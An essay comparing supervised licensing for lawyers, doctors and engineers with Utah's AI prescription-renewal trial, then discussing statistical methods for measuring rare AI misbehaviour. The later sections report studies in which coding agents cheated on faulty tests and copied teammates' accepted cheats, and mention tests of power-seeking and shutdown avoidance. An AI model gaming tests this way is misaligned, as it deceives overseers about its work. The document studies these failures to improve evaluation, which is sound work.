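Suppose a candidate is advising a tenant facing eviction. The candidate has an AI tool draft a memo, checks the law, rewrites most of the text and shows it to the supervisor. The supervisor points out an exception that the candidate missed, and a colleague suggests clearer wording. The candidate may accept all of this help. The Oregon State Bar reasons that competent lawyers often work together, but that even a minimally competent lawyer must be able to produce writing that is mainly their own.

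The candidate then submits the AI draft with the memo and highlights everything they changed, to show which parts are theirs. The draft counts as a "foundation document", as does an office template or any other secondary source whose wording the candidate borrowed. Only the candidate's own words count towards the minimum length, so a 2,000-word memo that keeps 600 words of the AI draft would be too short to be one of the three long pieces. The candidate also describes the research, the help from other lawyers and the use of AI on a cover sheet. Graders don't mark candidates down for borrowing, and they are sometimes wary of a routine document that comes without any source.

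The supervisor reads the cover sheet and must attest that the memo's legal analysis is accurate and that the memo reflects enough of the candidate's own knowledge, analysis and writing for the examiners to judge the candidate by it. The rules set no percentage limit on help. A supervisor who rewrote the central argument should refuse to sign, but one who only pointed out a missing exception could reasonably sign.

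The tenant then has to consent, and the candidate replaces names and places with general descriptions. Staff check this before sending the memo to the graders, who don't know who wrote it. Under the Oregon State Bar's *Supervised Practice Portfolio Examination (SPPE) Regulations for Portfolio Submission and Grading* (2025), graders first score sample documents together so that they apply the same standard, and two of them grade each piece of writing where possible. They also check the legal sources, and may check more of them if the candidate's only research was a Google search.

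| Result | Who decides | Usual reason | What the candidate can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred | Staff | A name left in or a form incomplete | Correct it and resubmit |
| Rejected | Grader | Too little legal analysis to assess | Submit a different piece |
| Not qualified | Grader | Below minimum competence | Read the feedback and submit a new piece |
| Qualified | Grader | Minimum competence shown | Count it towards the portfolio for three years |

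Oregon's draft rules for a second route, meant for law students, are stricter about outside help. The March 2025 draft in Oregon State Bar's *Meeting of the Licensing Pathways Development Committee* (2025) includes three open-book assignments, each designed to take at most ten hours over ten days. Students could use legal databases but would have to certify that they had no help from any person or AI. The ban makes sense because no supervisor could vouch for the students' work, but for the same reason it would be hard to enforce.

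### Why a failed document can't come back

Candidates on the supervised route can revise a document as often as they like before a grader sees it, but not afterwards. This is sensible because they could correct a graded memo just by following the grader's comments, while writing a new one shows whether they learned anything from them.

The original rules did not limit the number of final portfolios a candidate could submit, just as California and New York do not limit how many times someone can take the bar exam. Good candidates benefit greatly from being able to replace writings that fail. If each of a candidate's eight writings has a 90% chance of qualifying, the chance that all eight qualify the first time is 43%. If the candidate can replace each failed writing once, that chance rises to 92%.

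Replacements also give weak candidates more chances to pass by luck. Suppose someone has a 20% chance of passing with each piece of writing and never improves. Graders meet at least four times a year and a pass counts for three years, so this candidate could try about 12 times to fill each place in the portfolio. With the first submission limited to six pieces, the chance of filling all eight places would be about 55%.

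In practice, such a candidate would probably run out of suitable documents. They would need 40 on average, and a supervisor willing to attest to the accuracy of every one. Candidates also can't submit two writings for one remaining place in the hope that one qualifies. The Oregon State Bar made that rule to save graders' time, but the rule also stops candidates from using the graders to pick out their best work.

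AI evaluators could treat drafts in a similar way. They should normally let a model run its code, read the error message and fix the fault, because programmers work this way. If the model receives the grader's comments and repeats the task, its second score partly measures how helpful the comments were. Evaluators can avoid this by setting a new task of similar difficulty.

### Results so far

By 10 June 2024, 47 candidates had applied, and 62 lawyers from 57 employers had applied to supervise, according to the ABA Journal's *Oregon's alternative pathway to the bar proves popular*. Lewis & Clark Law School's *The First Attorneys Licensed Through Oregon’s SPPE Program* reports that four of the first five people to qualify were its graduates.

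In the first year, nobody qualified in less than seven months, and the average was 11 months. That average covers only people who had finished, so the typical time for everyone who started is probably longer. Every candidate had worked more than the required 675 hours by the time they completed the other requirements.

In February 2026, 42% of candidates passed Oregon's bar exam, and more than half of those who sat it were repeaters, according to the Oregon State Bar's *Exam Results* (2026). A pass rate for the portfolio would not be comparable. Candidates can keep replacing failed pieces, so the rate would mostly show how many people gave up or ran out of time. Portfolio candidates also need an employer before they can start, and people who have already been hired may be stronger than the average exam taker.

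The share of writings that qualify at first submission and the rate at which two graders agree would both be more informative. However, graders will sometimes agree by chance. If each passes 80% of writings, they would agree 68% of the time by chance, so 80% agreement would be only modestly better.

The original rules require yearly checks. The examiners compare a random sample of failed pieces with ones that passed, to see whether graders are consistent, and review several complete portfolios to see whether each shows minimum competence as a whole. But the rules do not list the results among the things the programme must post on its website.

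The Oregon State Bar also requires the examiners to collect data on malpractice claims and complaints against lawyers who qualify this way. These data will eventually be better evidence than any pass rate, but gathering enough will take years. If 2% of new lawyers faced a malpractice claim each year, 50 portfolio lawyers would average one claim a year. If they were twice as risky, they would average two, a difference too small to detect from a single year's figures.

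### Uneven supervisors, chosen samples and unclear authorship

Pampena's account of one candidate, Bayley Rea, illustrates several of the criticisms. Rea failed the bar exam after studying for it in hospital while her father was dying. She then asked one of the few law firms in a small town to supervise her, and qualified in about seven months.

The firm had trouble recruiting and expected Rea to stay, so it had reason to want her to pass. Her supervisor, Molly Tucker, reviewed all of her work and remained responsible for it. "[I]t's still my name and bar license going on it," Tucker told Pampena. That responsibility is a strong reason to catch mistakes before they reach a client, but a weaker reason to rate a future colleague harshly. Tucker also said that supervising had pushed her into areas of law she didn't normally practise. A supervisor who attests to a document's accuracy may therefore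 be fairly new to the subject, and so may the graders.

Graders judge the writings independently, and several of them see each candidate's work over time. These checks address the risk of a generous supervisor well for the writings, but much less well for interviews and negotiations, where the supervisor controls most of the evidence.

Candidates also choose what to submit. Suppose a candidate writes 40 documents and only half meet the standard. If the candidate or the supervisor can tell which half, they can easily find eight good ones for the portfolio. Like a model's pass@k score, the portfolio then shows what the candidate can do at their best but not how reliably they do it. Reliability matters because a client gets whatever the lawyer produces that day, even if knowing which work is good enough is part of competence. The examiners could reduce this problem by picking a few entries at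 random from the candidate's timesheets and asking for those documents.

Candidates can also choose writings from a narrow area of law. Under the handbook, a criminal lawyer could submit eight writings on different issues in Fourth Amendment law, which limits searches and seizures. The bar exam covers far more law. Portfolio candidates must pass law school courses in eight subjects, so the programme relies on the law schools for breadth.

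Assurance that candidates wrote the work they submit depends mostly on the honesty of the candidate and the supervisor, who usually both want the candidate to pass. A candidate who knowingly takes unreasonable credit for other people's work can lose their provisional licence. A grader could also spend ten minutes asking the candidate to explain a submitted document. Someone who wrote it should be able to say why they left out an obvious argument.

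Some people also suspect the route is easier than the exam. Tucker thinks it is probably harder in some respects, because the graders test whether someone can do a lawyer's work rather than how well they memorise answers. Rea found the negotiations difficult, partly because she had to create some of the opportunities herself. The programme worked for both of them, so their views are better evidence of how much work it takes than of how high its standard is.

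Other states have been cautious. New Hampshire already licenses some graduates through a special law school curriculum. The Pioneer Log's *Law school faculty establish new licensing procedure* (2023) names that curriculum as a model for Oregon's planned student route. Arizona lets some people who narrowly fail the bar exam qualify through supervised practice. California's Supreme Court rejected a proposed portfolio exam in October 2024. Washington's Supreme Court is considering one, and Pampena counts nearly a dozen states that are testing, studying or developing alternatives. For now, passing Oregon's portfolio doesn't qualify anyone to practise in another state.

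### Residents, engineers and the reliability of supervisors

Medicine has relied on supervised practice for much longer. American doctors train as residents after medical school, for at least three years in most specialties, and their supervisors give them more independence one task at a time. A new resident might perform a spinal tap with a senior doctor at the bedside, later with one elsewhere in the hospital, and eventually alone. Each of these steps is an entrustment decision, made separately for each procedure, so a resident may do one procedure alone while a supervisor still watches them perform another.

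Oregon borrowed this idea for interviews and negotiations. The grader has to decide whether they would let the candidate do the same work unsupervised in their area of practice. In a hospital, the people who make that decision have usually worked with the resident, and many of them contribute over several years. Oregon's grader did not see the interview or negotiation and relies on one supervisor's account.

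Ratings of a single performance are not very reliable, because supervisors differ in strictness and some patients or clients are easier than others. Studies of residents seeing patients often find that it takes ten or more ratings, from different supervisors, to reach a reliability of 0.8, where 1 is perfect consistency. If one rating has reliability r, the average of k independent ratings has reliability

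kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

If ten ratings are needed to reach a reliability of 0.8, one rating has a reliability of about 0.29 and two together have about 0.44. Oregon requires two interviews and two negotiations. If the same supervisor rates all four, the errors are also correlated, since a lenient supervisor is likely to be lenient every time. Two ratings may still be enough for a candidate far above the standard, but they aren't enough to decide a borderline case.

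Adding more ratings doesn't correct for leniency that most supervisors share. Medical educators call this "failure to fail". A supervisor may doubt a trainee but pass them anyway, to avoid an appeal or because the evidence seems too limited to justify ending a career.

Supervisors' judgements can still contain information that exams miss. *Performance during Internal Medicine Residency Training* (Papadakis et al., 2008) followed more than 66,000 American internists. Those with a low rating for professionalism during residency were later disciplined at about 1.7 times the rate of the others. Higher scores on the certification exam were separately associated with less discipline, which is a good reason to use both kinds of evidence.

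Engineers need much more experience to get licensed than Oregon's lawyers do. In addition to the exams, most states require about four years of increasingly responsible work from someone with an accredited degree. At 2,000 hours a year, that is about 12 times Oregon's requirement. Licensed engineers who know the applicant's work vouch for it, but the state board usually reads descriptions of the projects instead of grading the designs. Years of work are easy to verify, but they don't show how well someone worked or whether they repeated the same simple task for four years. Oregon examines some of its applicants' work far more closely.

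### Rare events and unobserved behaviour

A supervisor can see things that an exam would struggle to test. For example, when a client leaves out the most important fact because it is embarrassing, the supervisor can see whether the candidate asks for it. The supervisor also sees how the candidate handles a deadline, responds to criticism over several months and decides when to ask for help. Oregon's supervisors are meant to give credit to candidates who tell a client that they need to look something up, while a multiple-choice exam generally rewards a guess.

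But a few months of practice may not include the situations that matter most. If a serious conflict of interest comes up once every 2,000 hours of work, only about 29% of candidates would face one in 675 hours. About 98% of engineers would face a problem that rare during their four years of experience, though their supervisors might not be there to see how they handle it. An exam can put a rare problem in front of every candidate. Oregon could do the same with its simulated exercises, which it currently uses for candidates who can't find enough suitable work.

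It is harder to learn how people behave when they think nobody is checking. Before an interview that counts towards the portfolio, the client must be told that the supervisor is there to assess the candidate, so the candidate knows too. Someone who neglects dull cases or bills for hours they didn't work is unlikely to show it in that meeting. Over several months, a supervisor may notice unanswered calls or implausible bills, but a candidate who hides mistakes well can look the same as one who makes none. Unannounced checks of files and bills would catch some of this, as would asking clients about the candidate in private.

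## Utah's supervised trial of AI prescription renewals

In January 2026, Utah announced a trial in which an AI system renews prescriptions and doctors check less of its work over time, much as a hospital gives a resident more independence. Normally only licensed professionals can legally prescribe, but Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive state rules for a company for a limited time while it gathers evidence. It did so for Doctronic, which runs a health chatbot and a telehealth service.

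The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes the procedure. Despite the title, both sides signed it in October 2025. A patient proves who they are, photographs a pill bottle or its label, and answers the chatbot's questions about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent illness. The system also checks a database for a newer prescription. If the case fits its guidelines, the system recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor. The system may renew about 190 listed drugs, including vitamin C and blood thinners, but it may not start a new drug, change a treatment or renew controlled substances.

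### Three phases of review

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review | When they review it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal decision | Before the pharmacy receives it |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal decision | Afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month | Afterwards |

Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reported that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. The agreement sorts the drugs into at least nine classes, so this rule would mean at least 2,250 reviews. But the agreement requires doctors to review prescriptions for only the first 250 patients, whatever drugs they take. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), an article in JAMA Health Forum, gives the same figure as the agreement. Doctronic may have chosen to do more than the agreement required.

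That would have been a better rule. Hospitals clear a resident for one procedure at a time, but phase one of Utah's trial uses 250 patients to cover about 190 drugs. If each patient renewed one drug and all the drugs were prescribed equally often, about 50 of them would never come up in that phase. A doctor's approval of a vitamin renewal is also poor evidence that the system can spot a patient who should stop taking a blood thinner.

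The agreement doesn't set a pass mark either. It lists measures, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but not the rate required to move to the next phase. State officials have said Doctronic must first demonstrate "consistent safety", so reaching 250 patients isn't enough by itself, but they have a lot of freedom to decide what would be enough.

### What 91% and 97% agreement count

In May, the state published a data sheet on the trial's first five months, which Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026) quotes. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. *Doc in a Box* reports that doctors agreed with 97% of the recommended renewals, while Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives both 97% and 91%.

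Both figures are right. The first doctor to review a recommended renewal agreed with it 91% of the time. In the other 9%, that doctor wanted more information, and a second doctor reviewed the case. In 97% of all cases, at least one of the two thought the renewal was appropriate. For 1,000 requests, the percentages work out as follows.

| AI's decision | Doctors' view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First doctor agreed | 655 |
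| Renew | First doctor wanted more information, second approved | 43 |
| Renew | Neither doctor approved | 22 |
| Pass to a doctor | Doctor agreed that this was necessary | 193 |
| Pass to a doctor | Doctor thought the AI was too cautious | 87 |

The 97% figure has the same flaw as unlimited retakes, where only people who fail sit again. A second doctor could approve a renewal that the first had questioned, but apparently nobody sought a second opinion on renewals that the first had approved, so the second review could only raise the agreement rate. The second doctors approved only about two thirds of the questioned renewals, well below the 91% that first doctors approved overall, which suggests that many of the first doctors' doubts were reasonable. The 91% figure better reflects how often a single doctor would have approved the renewal.

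A disagreement can be harmless, as when a doctor wants a recent blood test that turns out to be normal. About three months into the trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's web page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that no one had told the state of a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the disagreements from no risk to "minor-to-moderate risk". But every prescription still needed a doctor's approval at that stage, so doctors deserve part of the credit for the lack of reported incidents.

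### How independent were the reviewers?

The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and the company also supplied the risk ratings. The state has since started an independent review. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides for the medical licensing board, reports that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. To test that properly, two doctors would have to judge the same random sample of cases separately, because second opinions on disputed cases don't measure how often doctors agree in general.

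Another problem is that the doctors based their judgements on information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgets to mention a stomach ulcer and the chatbot doesn't ask, the AI and the doctor can agree on an unsafe renewal. Alan Smith, who chairs the licensing board, raised this point at its May meeting. That month, in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the state also considered making access to patients' existing health records a condition of the trial. The state's slides now list improved requirements for records among the changes to the trial.

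Reviewers who see the AI's recommendation first may also tend to accept it. The outside evaluators could give doctors the full health record without the recommendation and compare the two decisions. They could also add some unannounced cases with known errors to find out how many the usual reviewers catch.

In Oregon, the supervising lawyer stays responsible for a candidate's work. Utah's licensing division, by contrast, has agreed not to discipline a Doctronic doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the AI handled, if the doctor had no direct contact with the patient. Patients can still sue. But phase three is hard to call supervised practice, because most prescriptions will carry the name of a doctor who neither reviewed them nor answers to the division for them.

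### The medical board's request to stop

In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the trial immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The board complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that every renewal needs a fresh clinical decision, because a patient may have developed side effects, started another drug or come to need a different dose.

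The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. They also noted that the board's role is advisory. A doctor's approval of every renewal is a good reason to let phase one continue, but it doesn't answer the objection to renewals that no doctor assesses in advance, which begin in phase two.

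Other groups shared the board's concerns. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objected that renewals can depend on overdue laboratory tests and changes in a patient's condition. The American College of Physicians (2026) argued that agreement rates alone don't establish safety. The board voted unanimously in May to ratify its letter and asked for a joint meeting, according to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026). The state has since set up a working group with the board and removed some drugs from the list, including one for irregular heartbeats.

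Fierce Healthcare reported that the trial was still in phase one about seven months after it began. In July, Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. The original agreement lasted 12 months from October 2025 and allows one extension of up to a year. The state would have to grant that extension for the trial to continue past October 2026.

In October, Utah expanded the wider programme by approving three more trials that could eventually let AI provide care plans and medicines without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). These trials have outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*).

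### From 250 patients to 100,000 renewals

If doctors find no serious error in the first 250 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, by the rule given earlier for records with no errors. At that rate, 100,000 renewals a year would include 1,200 serious errors. The 1.2% bound assumes that reviewers catch every serious error. If they catch half, the bound doubles to 2.4%.

The evidence is much weaker for any one kind of drug. If 250 patients were divided evenly among nine drug classes, each class would have about 28, and 28 cases without an error are too few to rule out an error rate of 10%.

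If phase two brought the total to 1,250 patients checked without a serious error, the bound would fall to 0.24%, or 240 serious errors in 100,000 renewals. However, Fierce Healthcare reports that doctors will check only 10% of cases in phase two. If so, they will have checked about 350 patients by the end of it, and the bound will still be about 0.9%. The state can amend the plan in writing, but it told the board in April that phase two requires doctors to review renewals soon after the system issues them.

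In phase three, random checks would show roughly how common errors are but would miss most of them. If one renewal in 1,000 contained a serious error, 100 patients would be affected in 100,000 renewals, and a sample of 5% to 10% would include only five to ten of them. Doctors would see those cases after the pharmacy had received the prescription. Random checks are therefore a reasonable way to monitor a system that has already proved safe, but they do little to protect patients while its safety is unproven.

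Whether one error in 1,000 is too many depends on how often doctors make errors. Doctronic argues that doctors often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient. Delay can also be harmful, since someone who runs out of a blood pressure drug may stop taking it. The trial has no comparison group, so it can't show whether the AI does better or worse than the usual process. The state could randomly assign requests to the AI or the usual process and have independent doctors with full records judge the results.

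A large AI system's mistakes also follow a different pattern from doctors' mistakes. A doctor who misunderstands a drug interaction puts their own patients at risk, while the same error in Doctronic's system may endanger every patient on those two drugs. But the company can correct the error for everyone at once, which nobody can do for a thousand doctors.

Supervised practice also needs to be supplemented with deliberate attacks, because a supervisor could watch the system handle thousands of honest patients without seeing anyone try to trick it. An outside team that attacked the system found potential vulnerabilities. The state concluded that typical users faced little risk and that hard limits would stop the system from dispensing controlled substances.

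### Proposals to license clinical AI

Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, proposed with colleagues in 2025 that AI systems should need a licence to practise medicine, much as clinicians do. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), Bressman criticised Utah for not demanding data on prescription renewals before the launch. Doctronic's main published evidence was its own scientists' study of 500 telehealth consultations, in which the AI's diagnosis matched the doctor's about 80% of the time. Diagnosing a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether an existing prescription is still safe.

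A more specific proposal would require a model to match the median human score on medical exams and then work under supervision. The exam would exclude few current models, and it wouldn't test whether a model can get the facts from a patient, so nearly all the useful evidence would have to come from the supervised stage.

A similar route is one of four possible models in Utah's slides. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would evaluate the system's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and the licensing division would then enforce professional rules. The FDA's role looks doubtful for now because the agency has indicated it will take a hands-off approach.

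The Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours wider use of AI, has written a template for state laws that would license AI medical services. Lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills, many of them based on it. Cicero's health policy director attributes the opposition mainly to doctors' fears for their income and jobs. Doctors have an interest in keeping this work, but AI companies have at least as strong an interest in taking it over, and whether a patient on blood thinners needs to see someone doesn't depend on either.

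State licensing could also encourage developers to start in the state with the weakest requirements. The bar exam has a similar problem because its rules vary by state, but a lawyer can work in only so many places, while a chatbot could expand to millions of patients within months.

Discipline is also difficult because a model, unlike a doctor who may lose a licence, has no career to protect. Any penalty therefore has to fall on the company. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes Utah's latest proposal, a draft bill posted on 24 November that would hold the company accountable as a healthcare provider and give it no protection from malpractice claims.

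The draft classifies clinical AI by how much it can do before a doctor reviews its work. An assistive system takes clinical action only after a licensed provider approves it. A directive system acts under an approved written protocol, and a provider reviews the action later. An integrated autonomous system diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review, which the draft defines as a provider's evaluation of "the specific output for the specific individual" before the output reaches the patient. Under these definitions, Doctronic's system appears to be assistive in phase one, directive in phase two and mostly autonomous in phase three. These classes show when a doctor will look at a case more clearly than the word "supervised" does.

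### Does an update restart the count?

A doctor keeps the same licence while learning new things, and boards rely on continuing education or periodic assessments to check that the doctor is still competent. Software can change far more in a day than a doctor can. Doctronic's agreement allows for regular updates, and even for training the AI on feedback from patients' outcomes, but it has no rule that restarts the 250-patient count after a change.

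Doctronic is likely to make its system approve more renewals. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to do so, since doctors had found 31% of its referrals too cautious. Those referrals make up 87 of every 1,000 requests in the table above. A looser system would probably also approve some of the 193 requests that doctors agreed it should refer to them. The earlier 91% agreement rate would no longer apply, because the added renewals would come from the cases that the system had treated as most doubtful.

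Restarting after every update would be too strict. Phase one has already lasted more than half a year, so a company that changed its model every few months might never leave it. It would then have a reason to keep an old model with known faults.

The state could instead require Doctronic to test each update on past cases that weren't used to train it. Doctronic must log every decision, so it could run the new version on, say, 2,000 old requests before releasing it. If the old and new versions disagree on 60, independent doctors could judge those without knowing which version made which decision. If the doctors prefer the new version in 45 cases and the old one in 15, the update is very probably an improvement on cases like these.

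The comparison would miss errors that both versions make. It also tests only the final decision, because the old conversations are fixed. A new version might ask different questions and miss the ulcer that the old one found. The system should therefore go back to review before release if the underlying model or the way it questions patients changes, at least for the riskier drugs. Rerunning past cases would usually be enough for a corrected dosage table. Either way, the permission should name the version it covers, so that a company can't use one model's record to release another.

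## Testing for rare misbehaviour in alignment evaluations

Utah's first 250 patients are a small sample for a system that may renew 100,000 prescriptions a year. The problem is worse for a general-purpose AI model, which might handle a million requests a day. If such a model misbehaves once in 100,000 uses, for example by deceiving its user, it will do so about ten times a day.

Alignment evaluators therefore repeat tests to measure how often a model misbehaves, whereas dangerous-capability evaluators repeat them to help show whether a model can do something at all. One genuine success is usually enough to show a capability, but measuring a low rate of misbehaviour takes a huge number of trials. The table applies the earlier rule for clean records to a model that handles a million requests a day.

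| Trials, all clean | Chance of this result if the true rate is 1 in 100,000 | Highest rate still plausible | Bad acts a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.9% | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 99% | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 90% | 0.03% | 300 |
| 100,000 | 37% | 0.003% | 30 |
| 300,000 | 5% | 0.001% | 10 |

A developer can afford 300,000 trials if each needs only a short answer, but the same number would cost $3 million at the $10 a run that AISI spent on its long cyber tasks.

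Misbehaviour can be rare because few requests lead to it, or because a given request leads to it only occasionally. Models choose their words partly at random, so the same request can get a thousand safe answers and then a harmful one. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, but gave at least one harmful response to 74% of them when it answered each one 10,000 times. It looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B with few answers per request, but less safe after 1,000.

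### Forecasting from near misses

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to learn more from a small test by estimating how likely a bad answer was, rather than recording only whether each answer was bad. A test with no bad answers can still show how close the model came to giving one.

The evaluator starts with perhaps 1,000 requests like those the model will get in use, and estimates the probability p of a bad answer to each. The evaluator can sample many answers and count the bad ones. If the behaviour is a specific piece of text, the evaluator can instead calculate p directly from the probabilities the model gives to each word.

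Next, the evaluator keeps the ten requests with the highest p. The highest of 1,000 is roughly a one-in-1,000 request, and the tenth highest is roughly one in 100. The evaluator converts each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and fits a straight line

log S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where S(ψ) is the share of requests that score above ψ. Extending the line gives the score that only one request in n should exceed, −(log n + b)/a, which the evaluator converts back to a probability.

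The method in effect assumes that −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose p is 10^−4 for the one-in-100 request and 10^−3 for the one-in-1,000 request, so the exponent shrinks by a quarter, from −4 to −3. If it keeps shrinking at that rate, p is 10^−2.25, or 0.6%, for the one-in-10,000 request, 2% for the one-in-100,000 request and 5% for the one-in-a-million request. A developer whose worst test request had a 0.1% chance of a bad answer should then expect a million requests from users to include one with a chance of about 5%.

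The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of very large values. Under this theory, the highest of many independent draws tends towards one of three patterns for a wide range of distributions. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution. They chose it partly by analogy with how models improve during training, so the case for it depends mostly on how accurate the forecasts are.

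### How accurate the forecasts were

In the first experiments, which concerned misuse, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics and tested four of Anthropic's models. From as few as 100 requests, they forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fits a normal curve to all the scores. A factor of 50 is a large error, though many of the probabilities were tiny and the true maximum depends partly on luck. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. Underestimates are the dangerous kind of error, and they occurred 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

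Those figures are for the probability of one exact harmful answer. In a smaller experiment, the team sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained key information in any wording. The average error fell to a factor of about 1.5. A developer would most want to know about cases where no request in the test had more than a 50% chance of a harmful answer but a later request did. The forecast gave warning in 75% of these cases.

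Another experiment was closer to an alignment evaluation. The team wrote about 100,000 sets of standing instructions, like those a company uses to turn a model into a sales or medical assistant. Under these instructions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered two-option questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself. The forecasts of its highest chance of choosing the bad option were off by 5 percentage points on average. When no instructions in the test had pushed that chance above 50%, the error was 14 points, only slightly less than the simpler method's 18. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the answers may also differ from what the model would do in a real task.

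### Requests that the test leaves out

Jones and colleagues assume that the test requests come from the same distribution as real ones. They could check forecasts only up to 90,000 requests, so a forecast for a billion goes far beyond the evidence.

A later test on real conversations was less encouraging. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, forecast the highest chance that a model would begin its reply to a toxic message with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was about 60 times too low. They point to two assumptions that can fail: that the scores follow a straight line far enough, and that the test includes any rare kind of request that causes the worst failures.

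Suppose one request in 50,000 is of a kind that makes a model misbehave half the time. A test of 1,000 requests has a 98% chance of including none of them, while a million real requests would include about 20. Extrapolating from the model's scores on ordinary requests cannot predict how it will behave on these rare ones.

Schwarzer and Niekum suggest training the model so that its worst failures become easier to forecast. On the toxic messages, this cut the squared error to about a third while changing the model very little. They trained only small models, though, and the method can't be expected to cover kinds of request that nobody thought to include.

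Other methods reduce the number of samples needed to estimate p. Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer by using importance sampling, a standard technique that draws samples where a rare event is more common and then corrects for the difference. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, report a larger reduction on one small model. But both methods need access to the model's internal calculations. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, avoid this by using artificial prompts, so their results can be used to compare models but not to estimate how often real users would see a failure.

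The choice of requests matters at least as much as the resources each estimate takes. Angell and colleagues found that an innocent rewording could change p by several powers of ten. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes OpenAI's deployment simulation, which therefore starts from real use. The developer takes past conversations, removes identifying details, has the new model write the next reply and checks the results. It can publish the expected rate of misbehaviour before release and later compare it with what users encounter. The method still misses very rare events and new kinds of use. It is hardest to apply when the model uses tools, because the developer has to recreate the files and systems the model was working with.

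### Attempts that share memory or teammates

A million trials provide much less evidence if they influence one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade cheating to pass the test and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete.

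When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted then cheated themselves, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Teammates caused only part of that jump. The team instructions included a sentence promising that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 44% of agents working alone cheated when they read it. Teams with honest records may also have had problems on which cheating was harder. Vaid got better evidence from an experiment in which he planted the cheat. Adding one accepted cheat to a record that had none raised cheating from 44% to 96% in the main model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and from 9% to 86% in the older GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test every time.

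An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw those cheats in the record still cheated. Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating more when nobody had marked the cheat as accepted. In one such experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

Memory of earlier attempts also affected later ones. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted on one problem cheated on a new problem 70% of the time if they stayed in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Starting afresh therefore removed most of the effect, although more detailed notes about the cheat might carry over more of it.

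The experiments used one kind of task and mostly one model, and Vaid planted most of the first cheats. But similar behaviour has occurred without a planted cheat. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes an exploit that spread among agents through a shared library of accepted proofs. OpenAI's agents also picked up bad behaviour from a shared message board. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that the agents that found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how much they influenced one another.

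Such attempts can't count as separate trials. Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 agents in ten teams of 100. One agent cheats, and its whole team copies it. If the evaluator treats this as 100 cheats in 1,000 independent trials, the 95% confidence interval for the cheating rate is about 8% to 12%. But cheating started in only one of the ten teams, and the 95% interval for the share of teams where it starts is 0.3% to 45%.

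Testing agents one at a time keeps the trials independent but can badly underestimate the danger. If each agent has a 0.1% chance of starting to cheat and everyone on its team follows, about 9.5% of teams of 100 will cheat. Evaluators should test agents alone to measure how often misbehaviour starts, then test whole teams if people will use the model that way, counting each team as one trial.

### Models that recognise a test

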